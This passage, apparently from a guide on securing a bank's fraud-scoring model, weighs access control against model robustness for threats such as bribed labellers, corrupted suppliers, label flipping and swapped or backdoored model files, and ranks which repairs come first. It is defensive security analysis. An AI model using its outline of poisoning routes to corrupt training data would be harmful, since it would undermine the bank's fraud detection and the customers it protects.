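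The model team might argue instead that people will always make mistakes with permissions, so the bank should choose a model that tolerates some false data. This need not reduce accuracy much. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, eight of ten models reached about 96 per cent accuracy or more on clean data, so a developer could choose among them partly by how well they withstand false labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, random forests were much less sensitive to label changes than two linear models. However, both studies concern indiscriminate label changes, and a model that tolerates random errors may still learn a consistent false pattern about one merchant.

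Suppose first that a criminal has bribed a labeller. Stronger login doesn't help, and the bank still needs the labels, so the security team's argument fails here. The retraining test can help the bank decide how many labels one person should be able to write before somebody else checks a sample. The model team's argument is stronger. If 1,000 targeted changes do no measurable harm, and checks would expose the labeller well before then, the bank can reasonably accept the remaining risk.

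Both arguments are weak when an intruder has corrupted a supplier that the bank trusts. Even if the bank's own roles are perfect, the corrupted data may arrive with the supplier's valid signature. Many companies are in a similar position with public data. Of the practitioners whose training data were closed to outsiders, 17.4 per cent still took more than half of the data from public sources. A robust model provides little assurance either, because a supplier may deliver 100,000 records at once, and a test with 12,000 changed labels does not show how the model would respond to that many. The bank would have to run a separate test with a whole delivery altered, and then limit how much of the training data can come from one supplier.

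The security team is clearly right about an attacker who replaces the whole model, because the original's robustness no longer matters once the bank is running a different file. Only access control and a check of the file's hash address this directly. Testing the model can help a little. The bank can regularly run a fixed set of payments through the model in use and compare the scores with those recorded before release. This would expose a crude replacement, but not a backdoored copy that gives the same scores on those payments.

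In Shapira and colleagues' demonstration, training a review-scoring model to resist evasion lowered the two evasion risks from about 6.0 and 5.6 to 1.8 and 1.7, and left the risks to privacy and availability unchanged. These results were calculated using a method that assumed in advance which attacks the training would affect. The assumption is still sensible, and it applies to access flaws too, because a model that resists crafted payments does not stop a thief from downloading the curated store.

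### Which repair comes first

The bank can leave some findings out of the model tests. Whoever controls the preparation job, the training job or the code-deployment account can alter the data or the model almost without limit, and 30 training runs would only confirm the danger. The bank should fix these routes first, starting with the easiest repair. For example, it should withdraw the analyst's old support role without waiting for a score.

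Routes that have to stay open, such as labelling and purchased data, come next if a realistic number of changes made the model violate an objective. The bank can rank these routes by comparing how quickly an attacker could make that many changes with how quickly the bank would notice. For example, if an attacker needs either 250 false labels or 20,000 false records from the supplier, the supplier route may still be more urgent. One corrupted delivery could contain all 20,000 records, while a careful attacker using the labeller's stolen account would need 13 days to enter the 250 labels.

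If a confirmed route did no measurable harm in the model test, the bank can leave it until the next regular round of repairs, provided the limits that kept the number of changes small stay in place. Read access needs separate treatment because copying the data may itself do harm. If the testers find a weakness in the model that no known identity can exploit, the bank should record it and look again whenever roles or suppliers change.

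Each repair also changes what the next test should assume about the attacker. If the bank allows a labeller only 100 unchecked labels a day and starts reviewing the accounts every week, a thief can make at most 700 unchecked changes between reviews. The retest should use 700 changed labels instead of 12,000.
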